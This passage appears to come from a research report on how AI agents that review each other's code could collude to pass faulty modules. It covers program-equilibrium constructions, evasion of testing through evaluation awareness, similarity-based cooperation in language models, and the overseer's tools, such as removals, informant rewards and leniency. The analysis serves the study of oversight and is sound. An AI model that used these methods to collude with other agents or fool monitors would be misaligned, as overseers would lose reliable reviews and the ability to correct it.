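The same theorem can also produce mutual reporting. Critch and colleagues define a mirror image of DUPOC called CUPOD, "cooperate unless proof of defection", which passes unless it finds a proof that the other program will report. Two copies of CUPOD with a large enough k report each other, even though CUPOD seems more forgiving than DUPOC, because "both programs report" is now the self-fulfilling statement. Reading each other's code therefore does not favour cooperation in general. It leads to collusion between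 copies of DUPOC, which need a proof before they pass, but not between copies of CUPOD, which need one before they report.

### Proof length and computing cost

The original FairBot can search through proofs of any length, which no real computer can do. Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for limited proof searches. Let p(k) be a statement about programs with search limit k. Suppose a proof system can prove, for all large k, that p(k) is true if p(k) has a proof of at most f(k) characters. If f(k) grows fast enough, the system can then prove p(k) for every k above some threshold.

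How fast f(k) must grow depends on step 2, where the system has to write out a check of one proof inside another. If the check is at most a fixed number of times as long as the proof it checks, f(k) only has to grow faster than the logarithm of k, because the proof has to include the number k, which takes about log k digits to write. For DUPOC, f(k) is k, which grows much faster than log k. Duclaux and colleagues used a weaker assumption. They proved that, for a concrete proof system, the length of the check is at most a polynomial of degree 16 in the length of the original proof, and that this bound is enough.

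Critch's theorem guarantees that a threshold exists but does not give its value, so a programmer cannot use it to choose k. The search is a bigger obstacle. With 100 possible characters, there are 10^200 texts that are 100 characters long, and a program that tried them in alphabetical order would not finish in any practical amount of time. Critch and colleagues reply that the theorem holds for any search order. If both programs try the known proof of their own cooperation first, they finish in a fraction of a second. However, a proof prepared in advance works only for the programs its author had in mind, which brings back part of CliqueBot's problem, and more flexible searches take longer.

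AI systems that are good at finding proofs could ease this trade-off. Language-model agents wrote most of the 159,000 lines of computer-checked proof in Duclaux and colleagues' project, which took about two months. But those proofs concern programs a few lines long. Nobody can yet prove that a large neural network will pass a given module, and Duclaux and colleagues leave extending their work to language models for future research.

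A program can pass without being certain that the other will. Critch and colleagues describe a variant that passes with probability q if it can prove that the other passes with probability at least q. Two copies both pass with probability at least 2q − 1, which is 90 per cent when q is 0.95. They also argue, but do not prove, that similar results may hold without formal logic, for any reasoner that can derive beliefs from other beliefs and represent those derivations and how much computation they take.

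### Whether different programs can cooperate

Proof-based programs can cooperate without being identical. Critch proved that any two programs cooperate if each is written to cooperate whenever it finds a proof that the other will, as long as both search far enough. The theorem limits each search to k characters plus an allowance that grows faster than linearly with the length of the other program's code. The two programs can have different authors, languages and values of k. According to Barasz and colleagues, they can also use different systems of logic if the systems have enough in common.

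However, each program must be able to predict what the other will do. DUPOC reports a program whose code is too tangled to analyse within the limit, even if that program would have passed DUPOC's module. Cooperation can also fail between programs with tidy code if one of them passes the other's module only because a search has failed.

PrudentBot, another program from Barasz and colleagues, shows the difficulty. FairBot passes the modules of programs that would have passed its own regardless, so it scores 2 when it could have scored 3 by reporting them. PrudentBot avoids this with a second check. It passes a module only if it can also prove that the other program would report DefectBot, which always reports. With no limit on proof length, and with a stronger logic for the second check, PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot but reports programs that always pass.

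Duclaux and colleagues constructed a version in which both searches have the same limit of k characters. No one knows whether two copies of it cooperate. Each copy reports DefectBot because its search for a proof that DefectBot will pass finds nothing. The other copy therefore has to prove that no such proof of at most k characters exists, and doing so may take more than k characters. The minimum length of proofs of this kind is an open problem in logic.

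### Simulation instead of proof

A program could also find out what the other will do by running it. The obvious version never finishes, because two such programs would simulate each other simulating each other without end. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, removes the regress with a small random chance of passing outright:

```
GroundedFairBot(other):
    with probability ε: return PASS
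    else: run other on GroundedFairBot
          and return the same verdict
```

When two copies meet, each level of simulation has probability ε of being the last. The chain eventually ends in a pass, which every level above copies, so both programs are certain to pass. Each verdict takes an average of 1/ε runs.

We can check when this is an equilibrium in the review case. Suppose that B submits GroundedFairBot and A submits a program that passes with probability x. B's program then passes with probability ε + (1 − ε)x. A gains 3 points if B's program passes and loses 1 if its own does, so it scores on average

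3[ε + (1 − ε)x] − x = 3ε + (2 − 3ε)x.

This increases with x as long as ε is below 2/3, so A does best by always passing. That condition is the same as 1 − ε being above 1/3, which was the threshold for the discount factor in the repeated game. Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's previous move. The thresholds match because the simulated run takes the place of the previous round, and 1 − ε takes the place of the chance that there was one.

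A small ε protects GroundedFairBot from exploitation but makes it slow. At 0.01, it passes an always-reporting program's module only 1 per cent of the time, but it needs 100 runs on average to reach a verdict against a copy of itself. At 0.5, it needs two runs on average and mutual passing is still an equilibrium, but an always-reporting program would exploit it half the time. Two runs would be practical even for a language model. The method requires that the other program cannot distinguish a simulation from the real review. A program that could tell them apart would pass in the simulation and report in the review.

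Coordinating through simulation is harder in larger groups. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, point out that if each of three programs simulates both of the others with probability 1 − ε, each simulation starts 2 − 2ε new ones on average. When ε is below one half, that is more than one, so the simulations multiply and may never end. Even with two players, Oesterheld's programs cannot support every outcome in Tennenholtz's folk theorem. Cooper and colleagues generalise the programs and recover a folk theorem if all of them can read a shared source of random numbers. They prove that without one, no simulation-based program can match Tennenholtz's result. AI agents on the same network could probably find such a source easily, such as a public feed of random numbers.

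Simulation avoids CliqueBot's brittleness, because Cooper and colleagues' programs respond identically to any two programs that act the same. Programs that use simulation can also collude with programs that use proof. Suppose A submits DUPOC and B submits GroundedFairBot. If there is a short proof that B's program passes, DUPOC passes. B's program then passes too, since it either passes outright or copies DUPOC. The statement "B's program passes" is therefore self-fulfilling, and Löb's theorem applies as before. This means that agents that had never agreed on a method could still collude.

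### Which equilibrium a population reaches

Code access adds equilibria, but mutual reporting remains one however well the agents can read each other, because if B's program always reports, A can do no better than to report too. Duclaux and colleagues asked which equilibrium a population of programs would reach, using the same scores as in the review case.

They first had to establish what each program does when it meets each of the others, which is hard to intuit. Critch and colleagues had set an exercise, marked "easy", about a program that reports if it can prove that its own passing would imply a report from the other. Their answer was that it passes the module of a program that always passes. Duclaux and colleagues proved that, with a large enough limit, it reports every program, including that one. A proof that it will report automatically satisfies its test, because a false premise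 implies anything, so its reporting is self-fulfilling.

To avoid such errors, they wrote their proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Of the 78 pairs that twelve programs can form, counting each program paired with its own copy, they settled 69 and showed that the other nine depend on the open problem about failed searches. They also settled what happens when DUPOC meets CUPOD, which Critch and colleagues had left open. The two programs are identical except that their verdicts are swapped, and the proof system treats the two verdicts symmetrically, so the programs must return opposite verdicts. Since no program can exploit DUPOC, DUPOC reports and CUPOD passes.

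The main analysis uses eight of the programs.

| Program | Rule | Result against DUPOC |
|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | Always passes | Both pass |
| DefectBot | Always reports | Both report |
| TitForTatBot | Does what the other program does to CooperateBot | Both pass |
| OBot | Passes only if the other program passes both CooperateBot and DefectBot | Both report |
| DBot | Does the opposite of what the other program does to DefectBot | Only DBot passes |
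| EBot | Reports if the other program passes DefectBot; otherwise passes if the other passes CooperateBot or a program that mirrors it | Only EBot passes |
| DUPOC | Passes only if it finds a proof that the other program passes | Both pass |
| CUPOD | Reports only if it finds a proof that the other program reports | Only CUPOD passes |

The results for DBot and EBot assume that DUPOC cannot find a short proof that one of its own searches fails.

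The equilibria of this game fall into three connected groups. In the first, both programs always pass and each agent scores 2. The second is a single equilibrium in which each agent chooses at random among CooperateBot, OBot and EBot. Both programs then pass with probability 11/18, and each agent scores 1.5 on average. In the third group, both programs always report and each agent scores 0.

DUPOC is the only program that appears in every fully cooperative equilibrium, always with a probability of at least 1/9. This minimum follows from the scores. These equilibria use only CooperateBot, TitForTatBot and DUPOC. DefectBot would earn 3 points against each CooperateBot and nothing against the other two, so if CooperateBot's share exceeded two thirds, a player would score more by switching to DefectBot. OBot exploits TitForTatBot in a similar way, so DUPOC must make up at least a third of the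 remainder. Programs that cooperate without checking much can therefore be part of a cooperative equilibrium, but only alongside enough programs that check carefully.

To see which group a population would reach, Duclaux and colleagues simulated a process in which programs meet at random and those that score above average become more common. They started from 1,000 random mixtures of the eight programs, and every one ended in full cooperation. In 955, CooperateBot, TitForTatBot and DUPOC all survived. A company could create a similar process by accident if it regularly replaced its lowest-scoring review programs with copies of the highest-scoring ones.

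The result holds up fairly well when the assumptions change. Populations also ended in full cooperation in every run with libraries of seven and twelve programs, and in 97.5 per cent of runs with a library of ten. The library of ten included a program that cooperates with everyone except DUPOC, which gave DefectBot an advantage over DUPOC. With the original eight programs, the figure is 95.9 per cent if DUPOC can find short proofs that its searches fail. The remaining populations were still at full defection when the simulation ended.

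These exceptions suggest that the cooperative programs are weak when rare. Suppose that a share d of the population is DUPOC and the rest is DefectBot. DUPOC scores 2 when it meets a copy and 0 otherwise, so it averages 2d, while DefectBot averages 0. DUPOC therefore always has an advantage, but a tiny one when d is small. The simulations also deduct no points for proof search. If each search deducted even 0.01 points, DUPOC would spread only once it made up more than 0.5 per cent of the population. Its average starting share in the simulations was 12.5 per cent.

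## Theory and simulation of partial code transparency

AI agents rarely see each other's full code, let alone the billions of weights inside a language model. B may know only that A runs on the same model, or may have seen how A reviewed other modules. This partial information can support collusion only if it ties B's verdict closely enough to A's.

In the review case, if A replaces a program that passes with one that reports, it gains 1 point from its own verdict but loses 3 points times any fall in the probability that B passes. The tie is close enough to leave A no reason to switch if that fall is at least one third. Under full transparency, where two copies of CliqueBot read each other's full text, the probability falls from 1 to 0, which is three times the fall needed.

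### Changes that the other agent cannot see

Duclaux and colleagues say that an agent has undetectable deviations if it can always swap its program for one that looks the same to the other agent but returns whichever verdict the agent prefers. They prove that if both agents have undetectable deviations and neither chooses its program at random, the equilibrium outcomes are the same as in the game without any access to code. In the review case, the only equilibrium outcome is then mutual reporting.

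Suppose that A and B have submitted programs that pass each other's modules. If A swaps in a look-alike that reports, B's program receives the same information as before, so it still passes, and A scores 3 rather than 2. The original pair was therefore not an equilibrium.

The content of the information can matter more than the amount. Suppose that B can read all of A's 10,000-line program except one line, which can reverse the verdict. B then cannot deter A from reporting. A single bit would be enough to deter A if it reliably showed whether A's program would pass.

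Testing has the same problem. Suppose that B cannot read A's program but can try it on a thousand sample modules before the review. A could submit a program that passes all thousand samples but reports the real module. Duclaux and colleagues point out that tests can deter this only if the program cannot distinguish the real case from a test. They compare the problem to evaluation awareness, in which an AI system recognises that someone is testing it. A model that behaves differently under test is harder for both its overseer and its fellow agents to trust.

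The theorem limits how much knowing that they run on the same model can help two agents collude. If A's verdict can depend on instructions or stored notes that B cannot read, A can report without changing anything B knows about A. The shared model then helps them collude only to the extent that the weights, rather than the hidden instructions or notes, determine the verdict.

### Programs that act on beliefs

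To model cases between full code and no useful information, Duclaux and colleagues give each program a belief, which is a list of probabilities over the programs the other agent might have submitted. The program works out what it would do against each candidate. It passes if the candidates whose modules it would pass have a combined probability of at least α, the caution parameter.

Suppose that B submits the belief-based version of DUPOC, which passes only programs that it can prove would pass it. Its belief about A is 50 per cent DUPOC, 30 per cent CooperateBot and 20 per cent DefectBot. It would pass the first two, which total 80 per cent, so it passes A's module at a caution level of 0.8 and reports it at 0.9. If A did submit DefectBot, the version with a caution level of 0.8 loses a point. A program can therefore exploit DUPOC when DUPOC acts on a belief, but not when it reads the full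 code.

The simulations use the same eight programs and scores as before. Each belief gives the most weight to the program the other agent actually submitted and to programs similar to it. Duclaux and colleagues measure similarity in two ways. The behavioural measure counts how many of the eight programs would receive different verdicts from the two programs being compared. The syntactic measure counts the edits needed to turn one program's code structure into the other's, relative to the size of the larger program.

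They define transparency as the share of the uncertainty about the other program's identity that the information removes, from 0 if the information is useless to 1 if it identifies the program. As a rough guide, if the remaining probability is spread evenly over the seven wrong programs, a transparency of 0.14 corresponds to 43 per cent confidence in the right one, and 0.48 to 74 per cent. Guessing blindly would give 12.5 per cent.

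Duclaux and colleagues varied transparency in steps of 0.01 and calculated the equilibria at each step. They also repeated their population simulations. The table shows the lowest transparency at which there is an equilibrium where mutual passing is certain.

| Caution level | Behavioural similarity | Syntactic similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
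| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The change at each threshold is abrupt. With behavioural similarity and a caution level of 0.8, every equilibrium at a transparency of 0.47 is mutual reporting. At 0.48, a fully cooperative equilibrium appears and every simulated population reaches it. The same happens at every other threshold, even though mutual reporting remains an equilibrium throughout.

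The thresholds are strikingly low. At a caution level of 0.5, programs collude even when they are far from sure which program they face, because mistaking one program for another does no harm if both call for the same decision. The last row follows from how the experiment generates beliefs. Short of full transparency, every belief assigns DefectBot at least a tiny probability, so a version of DUPOC that requires certainty can never reach it.

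The numbers will not carry over to language models. Nobody can list the programs that a language model might be, so there is no obvious way to say that B has removed 48 per cent of its uncertainty about A. All the programs in a given simulation also have the same caution level, so the results do not show whether trusting programs would survive alongside more cautious ones.

It is also unclear whether more transparency always helps colluders, a question Duclaux and colleagues leave open. More information lets a program respond to deviations it would otherwise miss, but it also changes the input to programs that were already cooperating, which may change their decisions. In the simulations with behavioural similarity, populations never settle in three narrow ranges of transparency below the thresholds. At a caution level of 0.9, for example, populations with a transparency between 0.34 and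 0.37 cycle among CUPOD, DUPOC, EBot and TitForTatBot. Mutual passing occurs about a fifth of the time in these ranges and vanishes at slightly higher transparency.

The table assumes that DUPOC cannot find short proofs that its own searches fail. If it can, there is a larger reversal. At the higher caution levels, full cooperation also appears at some low levels of transparency, disappears as transparency rises, and returns as it rises further. A company that reduced what its agents could learn about each other might then enable collusion that would otherwise have failed.

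### Agents that see only how similar they are

A single number measuring how much two agents differ can be enough to sustain collusion. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) studies agents that observe only how differently their programs make the decision at hand. One example has the same payoffs as the review case, with 1 point added to every score. Each agent submits a threshold and passes if the difference it observes is no larger than that threshold. The observed difference is the gap between the two thresholds plus random noise, drawn separately for each agent and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

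If both agents choose a threshold of 1, both always pass. Suppose A lowers its threshold to 0.9 to report more often. The gap is now 0.1, so A reports whenever its noise exceeds 0.8 (20 per cent of the time) and B reports whenever its noise exceeds 0.9 (10 per cent of the time). A gains 0.2 points from its own reports and loses 0.3 points from B's. B's behaviour shifts half as much as A's, which is more than the one third needed for deterrence.

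The example works because A cannot report more often without becoming measurably different from B. If the number were instead based on comparing the agents' writing style, or the libraries their code uses, A could report without changing the number, and the theorem on undetectable deviations would apply.

Oesterheld and colleagues show that a specially designed measure can support every outcome that full transparency can, even if the signal has only two values. More natural measures support fewer outcomes. The paper considers measures that treat the two agents alike, give their lowest values to copies, and reveal little when the value is high. In games like the review case, any equilibrium under such a measure gives both agents the same average score, unless another equilibrium is better for one agent and no worse for the other. Agents can therefore settle on an arrangement more easily, because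 they don't have to choose among ones that favor one of them.

Learning to collude this way was harder. Oesterheld and colleagues trained pairs of small neural networks on a more complex Prisoner's Dilemma, in which the networks took turns learning a best response to each other. In 26 runs from random starting points, the pairs generally ended in mutual defection. When the networks were first pretrained to do well against copies of themselves and against random opponents, 26 of 28 runs reached a partly cooperative equilibrium. The average score over all 28 was −2.77, compared with −1 for full cooperation and −5 for mutual defection. Agents built on the same model are similar from the start, but these results suggest that they would also need some prior tendency to treat similar agents differently from dissimilar ones.

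### Reasoning about a copy

A language model might have such a tendency because of how it reasons about copies of itself. *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) describes the argument. If A and B are near-copies, A's passing is evidence that B will pass too, and A prefers mutual passing to mutual reporting. Evidential decision theory, which judges a choice by what it indicates about the outcome, therefore recommends passing. Causal decision theory counts only what the choice causes, and A's verdict does not cause B's, so this theory recommends reporting even against an exact copy. Philosophers have disagreed about such cases since 1969.

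Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, turn the evidential argument into an equilibrium concept. Let b be the probability that B would make the same change if A changed its plan. Starting from mutual passing, A's expected payoff from switching to reporting is 3(1 − b), so it should keep passing if b is at least 1/3. Starting from mutual reporting, its expected payoff from switching to passing is 2b − (1 − b), which is positive if b exceeds 1/3. Mutual passing is therefore the only equilibrium of this kind when b exceeds 1/3, which removes the problem of equilibrium selection. The agents need no commitment, repetition or shared code if they accept the evidential reasoning.

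Many language models seem to accept that being similar to the other player is a reason to cooperate. Kundu and colleagues told nine models how similar they were to the other player in a single Prisoner's Dilemma. When the prompt did not mention similarity, all the models except the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time. As the stated similarity rose from 0 to 100 per cent, six models went from always defecting to always cooperating, completing the change between 60 and 80 per cent. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at 80 per cent similarity and not at all at 100 per cent. The models' written reasoning mostly concerned their own payoffs, so they do not appear to have cooperated out of generosity. Cooperation was much harder to sustain in a game with more than two players.

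The models were less careful about whether the similarity was relevant. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 responded even to scores that supposedly compared random coin tosses or die rolls. Models also tended to overrate their similarity to others when they could read the others' reasoning. An agent could exploit a partner like this by displaying a high score and then defecting. The same readiness to trust the scores makes collusion easier to start, although future models may examine them more critically.

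Agents may not need to share a model for this to work. Kundu and colleagues compared five models from four companies on four benchmarks, and most similarity scores were between 62 and 99 per cent. They also cite an experiment by Za, Panos and Cuheln in which cooperation depended on whether each model expected the other to reason as it did, not on whether the two were the same model. Mixing models from several companies might therefore do less to prevent collusion than it seems.

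Labels can still affect who works with whom. In *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026) placed nine to twenty-five agents from up to five model families in cooperative tasks. When the agents could see each other's model family, they split into clusters with the same label and used 55 per cent more tokens to reach a decision. Neither effect appeared when the researchers withheld the labels. The results suggest that visible labels can weaken coordination across a mixed group while drawing agents from the same family together. They do not show whether the clusters would collude, because the tasks did not involve an overseer.

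### Simulating another agent at a cost

An agent that doubts its partner could simulate it first. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies games in which one player can give up some of its payoff to learn exactly what the other will do. The paper assumes that the simulator then does whatever is best for itself. In the review case, A would report no matter what it learned about B, so it would never give up payoff to run the simulation. The GroundedFairBot programs avoid this problem because their code commits them to copying the simulated verdict.

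Simulation is more useful when the obstacle is trust. In the paper's main example, Alice decides whether to let a company's AI manage $100,000. If the AI is honest, Alice and the company gain $25,000 each. If it is dishonest, Alice loses her $100,000 and the company takes $150,000. Without simulation, Alice refuses. If she can pay $7,000 to simulate the AI, there is another equilibrium in which she simulates it five times out of six and otherwise trusts it without checking. The company then makes the AI dishonest only 7 per cent of the time. On average, Alice gains $16,250 and the company $25,000.

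Alice has to simulate just often enough to make the company indifferent between honesty and theft. Her costs do not affect that frequency, so she does not simulate more when simulation becomes cheaper. The cost does affect how often the company cheats, which would be 1 per cent of the time if simulation cost $1,000. However, as long as simulation costs anything, there is still an equilibrium in which Alice refuses without simulating.

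An agent that wants to propose collusion is in a position like Alice's, because the other agent might forward the proposal to the overseer. If A and B run on the same model, A could easily try the proposal on a fresh copy. The copy's response would be a good guide to B's only if A could reproduce B's instructions and memory and B could not tell a trial from a real approach. Kovařík and colleagues also assume that the simulation predicts the other player's random choices. A language model often gives different answers to the same prompt, so A might need many trials and would still face some risk.

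The ability to simulate can also destroy cooperation. In another of the paper's examples, two partners can start a profitable business, and one of them would protect the earnings with a password. If the other could easily simulate the choice of password, it would steal the money. The partner who would set the password foresees this and refuses to start the business, which leaves both worse off.

### Revealing secrets only to a committed partner

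Agents could avoid this problem if they could control which secrets they reveal and to whom. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) illustrates the problem with two countries on the verge of war. One country could avoid the war by letting inspectors confirm how strong its army is, but the inspectors would also discover a weak point that the other country could attack. The first country therefore refuses the inspection, and the two fight.

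The proposed solution is a program that reveals its owner's information only to programs committed to doing the same and to playing their part in an agreed plan. If one player submits a different program, the others share their information among themselves but not with that player, and punish it. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that such commitments can support any feasible outcome that gives each player at least what it could expect under punishment. This includes outcomes that players could not reach if they had to reveal their information unconditionally or keep it secret.

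A and B might need this if A's module had a second fault that B had overlooked. Knowing about the fault would let B write a more convincing approval, but also a more damaging report. A would want to reveal the fault only to a program that was bound to pass the module.

DiGiovanni and Clifton also give a version that does not require identical programs. It extends GroundedFairBot to private information and to more than two players, and uses a shared source of random numbers so that all the simulations end together. If the chance of cooperating outright is 1 per cent at each level, a player can gain at most about 2 per cent of the game's largest payoff by deviating.

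Code that reveals an agent's commitments may also reveal its secrets. To prevent this, DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest that agents place copies of themselves in a secure box, where the copies would inspect each other's full code and report only what the commitments allow. The box would delete its contents if a copy tried to send out anything else. They concede that current AI systems lack the necessary transparency and ability to commit. They also doubt that independently trained agents could understand each other's commitments unless their developers had coordinated. Agents built on the same model might understand each other's commitments more easily, but they would still need a way to prove which instructions they were running.

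## Theory of an overseer facing agents that may coordinate

In the calculations so far, the company has only set the scores. A real overseer can also act while the agents work, by removing agents it catches colluding or rewarding an agent that exposes the arrangement. Collusion among fast agents withstands removals much better than it withstands rewards.

### Removals and rewards

This illustrative calculation uses the scores of the review case, in points per day, and assumes that A and B observe each other clearly. Suppose the company catches each colluding pair at a random time, at an average rate of m per day, and removes both agents, which earn 0 from then on. A payoff L days ahead counts only if the pair has not been caught by then, which has probability e^(−mL). With discounting at rate r, the payoff has a weight of e^(−(r + m)L).

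Mutual passing is then worth 2/(r + m) to each agent. If A starts reporting B's faults, it earns 3 points a day until B reacts L days later and nothing after that, which is worth

3(1 − e^(−(r + m)L)) / (r + m).

The risk of removal continues during the lag, because B is still passing A's faulty modules. Passing is at least as good for A when

(r + m)L ≤ ln 3 ≈ 1.1.

Removals change the condition from rL ≤ ln 3 to (r + m)L ≤ ln 3, so the risk of removal affects the agents in the same way as impatience. If r is 0.1 per day and the company removes colluding pairs after an hour on average, m is 24 per day, and a pair can sustain collusion if it reacts within about 66 minutes. For agents that react in one second, (r + m)L is about 0.0003, far below ln 3. To break up such a pair by removals alone, the company would have to catch it within about 0.9 seconds on average.

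Now add a one-off reward of W points for exposing the arrangement. A collects W at once, on top of what it earns before B reacts, so passing is at least as good when

W ≤ (3e^(−(r + m)L) − 1) / (r + m).

As the lag shrinks to zero, the right-hand side tends to 2/(r + m), which is the whole value of future collusion. Very fast agents can therefore sustain collusion only if the reward is below that value.

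| Removals, with r = 0.1 | Longest lag that sustains collusion | Reward that ends collusion between very fast agents |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11 days | 20 points |
| After 27 hours on average (m = 0.9) | 26 hours | 2 points |
| After 1 hour on average (m = 24) | 66 minutes | 0.08 points |

Fast retaliation cannot cancel the reward for informing, because A receives all W points at once, before B can react. Ordinary credit for reported faults accumulates module by module, so B can cut it off by reacting sooner. B can still deprive A of future income from collusion, but A can guarantee itself 0 by always reporting, so within the game B cannot force A's later payoff below 0. Removals have little direct effect on a fast pair, but they matter here because they reduce what each agent gives up by informing.

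The calculation depends on several assumptions. If A and B value each other's scores as much as their own, informing has to bring in more than their combined income, so the reward must exceed 4/(r + m). If the company replaces a removed pair with copies that inherit its notes, and the agents care how those copies do, they may hardly count removal as a loss. Idowu and colleagues raise a similar problem for sanctions in general, since developers can reset, copy or slightly modify an agent at almost no cost.

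Removal is also a mild threat in this example, because a removed agent earns the same as an honest one. Suppose the agent also loses F points each time it is removed. Colluding then earns 2 − mF points a day on average, so honest reviewing is better if mF is above 2, however fast the agents are. With hourly removals, any penalty above a twelfth of a point would be enough. The company must also avoid removing honest pairs by mistake too often, because they would lose points as well.

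### Side deals between supervisors and agents

Economists studied reviewers who protect the people they review long before AI agents became a concern. *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985) models a principal (the equivalent of the overseer), a supervisor and an agent. In one example, a worker makes pieces, and an engineer checks a sample and reports how many are faulty. The principal sees only that the pieces arrive.

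If the engineer and the worker cannot make a secret deal, the principal can pay the engineer a fixed wage and reduce the worker's pay when the engineer finds faults. The engineer then has no reason to lie. If they can make a secret deal, they will choose whichever report brings them the most money and divide the gain. The report is then worthless, and the principal would do better not to hire an engineer.

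Tirole notes that the failure is less complete when the principal can observe something else that depends on quality, because it can then tie the supervisor's pay to that. The company could, for instance, take points from B when customers find faults in modules that B approved. It does not need to discover the deal, but customers must find the faults while B still cares about its score.

The parties to such deals often reward each other with favours. Workers may reward a lenient foreman by keeping the workshop calm, and defence contractors may hire officials who dealt with them. The principal may see the favour and still be unable to prove what it was for. When A and B review each other, the favour returned for a lenient review is another lenient review.

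Repetition lets the worker enforce these deals, since a worker who knows that a piece was faulty can tell at once whether the engineer covered for them. The principal would need a long record to tell whether the engineer was loyal. The colluders therefore observe each other better than the principal monitors either of them, which is one reason Tirole expects supervisors to side with the agents below them.

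Tirole concludes that organisations may want to keep these relationships short, and cites mobile civil servants, outside consultants and anonymous journal referees as examples. Rotation would be less effective against fast software agents. Reassigning partners every hour enters the calculation above in the same way as hourly removals, and would barely affect a pair that trades favours every few seconds. For rotation to have much effect, the company would need to change partners after every review and prevent the new partner from learning how an agent had treated the last one.

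Tirole also expects principals to limit what a supervisor can hand out. A supervisor who divides a fixed bonus among workers cannot enrich all of them by praising everyone, though a supervisor and a favourite can still gain at the others' expense. Fixed rules restrict the supervisor further, since a foreman who has no power to excuse an absence cannot trade excuses for favours. But such rules also ignore what the foreman knows. A company that merged code based only on automatic tests would avoid collusion between reviewers, but would also miss any fault that only a reviewer could spot.

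A supervisor can also collude with agents by not monitoring them. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) extends Tirole's model to agents who pay the supervisor to stop monitoring them. In its model, the principal can ignore this form of collusion when supervision is likely to produce information cheaply. In the review case, B might skim A's module so that it never notices the fault. An informant would then have nothing to report, and an auditor searching B's log for a fault that B had seen and concealed would find nothing.

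### When colluders keep secrets from each other

Tirole's engineer and worker know the same facts. *Collusion under Asymmetric Information* (Laffont and Martimort, 1997) studies agents who must agree on a plan without knowing each other's private information. The principal can exploit this, because an agent may lie to its fellow colluders just as it would to the principal.

Laffont and Martimort (1998), in *Mechanism Design with Collusion and Correlation*, consider a government that asks two people how much they value a public project and taxes them according to their answers. Both are tempted to understate the value. Because their valuations are correlated, the government can check each answer against the other and, if the two do not collude, get the truth at no extra cost. If they collude, they can coordinate their answers, and the government generally has to accept a less efficient project.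 But when the valuations almost always match, the government can come close to the ideal result by cancelling the project if the answers differ. This breaks the coalition's agreement, and little is lost because the valuations rarely differ.

The model assumes that colluders cannot credibly reveal their private information to each other, and that a third party enforces their agreement, although no court would. Laffont and Martimort describe this third party as a stand-in for repeated interaction and say that it gives an upper bound on what a coalition could achieve. Agents that can read each other's code might not need the third party, because a program equilibrium could enforce their agreement. Programs that disclose secrets only to committed partners could also remove the agents' uncertainty about each other's private information. An overseer may therefore be unable to rely on that uncertainty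 to prevent collusion when agents can read each other's code.

Another approach is to make collusion harmless. *Robustly Collusion-Proof Implementation* (Che and Kim, 2006) describes a buyer choosing between two suppliers whose costs are each equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. In a standard auction where the cheaper supplier wins and receives the other's bid, the buyer pays 2/3 on average, but the suppliers can raise the price to 1 by colluding. Che and Kim propose that the buyer pay a fixed 2/3 to the losing bidder, who must then pay the winner its bid to do the job. The suppliers keep whatever is left after the cost of production, and since the auction already gives the job to the cheaper one, they cannot gain by colluding.

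They call the general method "selling the firm to the coalition", and show that it works in many settings where agents are indifferent to risk. When the agents' information is correlated, the method needs more than two agents. The company could try something similar by giving A and B a fixed joint budget and deducting the full cost of every fault that ships. A and B would then bear the damage themselves, however well they coordinated. But the overseer must eventually be able to measure what it cares about. The method would not work for a fault that nobody ever traces, or for one that costs far more than the agents' whole budget.

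### Leniency for the first to report

Antitrust authorities offer colluding firms something like the reward W through leniency programmes, which reduce or cancel the penalty for a cartel member that confesses and supplies evidence. Idowu and colleagues cite the European trucks cartel, in which the manufacturer MAN avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion by revealing the cartel.

Motta and Polo (2003), in *Leniency programs and cartel prosecution*, model an authority that can investigate only some industries and prove guilt only some of the time. Suppose it has a 10 per cent chance of opening a case against a cartel and a 50 per cent chance of proving it, and that the full fine is 10 points. Each member's expected fine is 0.5 points before a case opens and 5 points afterwards. Leaving aside the value of future collusion, a reduced fine of 2 points for confessing is therefore attractive only after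 a case opens. In their model, a programme that excludes firms already under investigation gives no firm a reason to confess.

Leniency can also encourage collusion by lowering the fines firms expect to pay. Firms in the model can "collude and reveal", which means confessing whenever a case opens, paying the reduced fine, competing for one period and then colluding again. Motta and Polo still favour leniency for an authority that lacks the resources to prevent collusion, because confessions interrupt more cartels and free staff for other cases. If the authority has so few resources that it can rarely prove anything, leniency stops working too. An overseer of AI agents would therefore still need to be able to catch some collusion without confessions. It would also need to stop the agents from colluding again, which software might do within seconds of a confession.

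Spagnolo (2004), in *Divide et Impera*, goes further and proposes rewarding the first party to report with money from the other parties' fines. If the fines are large enough, this deters cartels completely. An earlier version of Motta and Polo's model favoured leniency for every firm that confesses, but they consider rewards like Spagnolo's politically unfeasible. An overseer that rewards agents with score points would face less political resistance. If the points came from the other colluders' fines, a pair of agents that share their income could not profit by staging a confession, because the reward would only move points from one to the other.

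More modest leniency can still deter collusion by making it riskier to join. *Divide et Impera. Optimal Deterrence Mechanisms Against Cartels and Organized Crime*, another version of Spagnolo's paper, uses Harsanyi and Selten's notion of risk, which in a simple two-player game asks what a player should do if the other is equally likely to make either choice. Without leniency, a fast agent risks almost nothing by proposing collusion. If B reports A's module, A loses 1 point a day for the second it takes to react. Now suppose that B can inform on A without being punished, and that A then pays a penalty of F. With m at 0.9 and r at 0.1, successful collusion is worth 2 points to A. If A thinks that B will inform with probability q, joining is better than honest reviewing only when

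2(1 − q) > qF.

If there is an even chance that B will inform, a penalty above 2 points keeps A out. With a penalty of 6 points, a one-in-four chance is enough to keep A out. Speed does not help A, because the penalty is also a lump sum.

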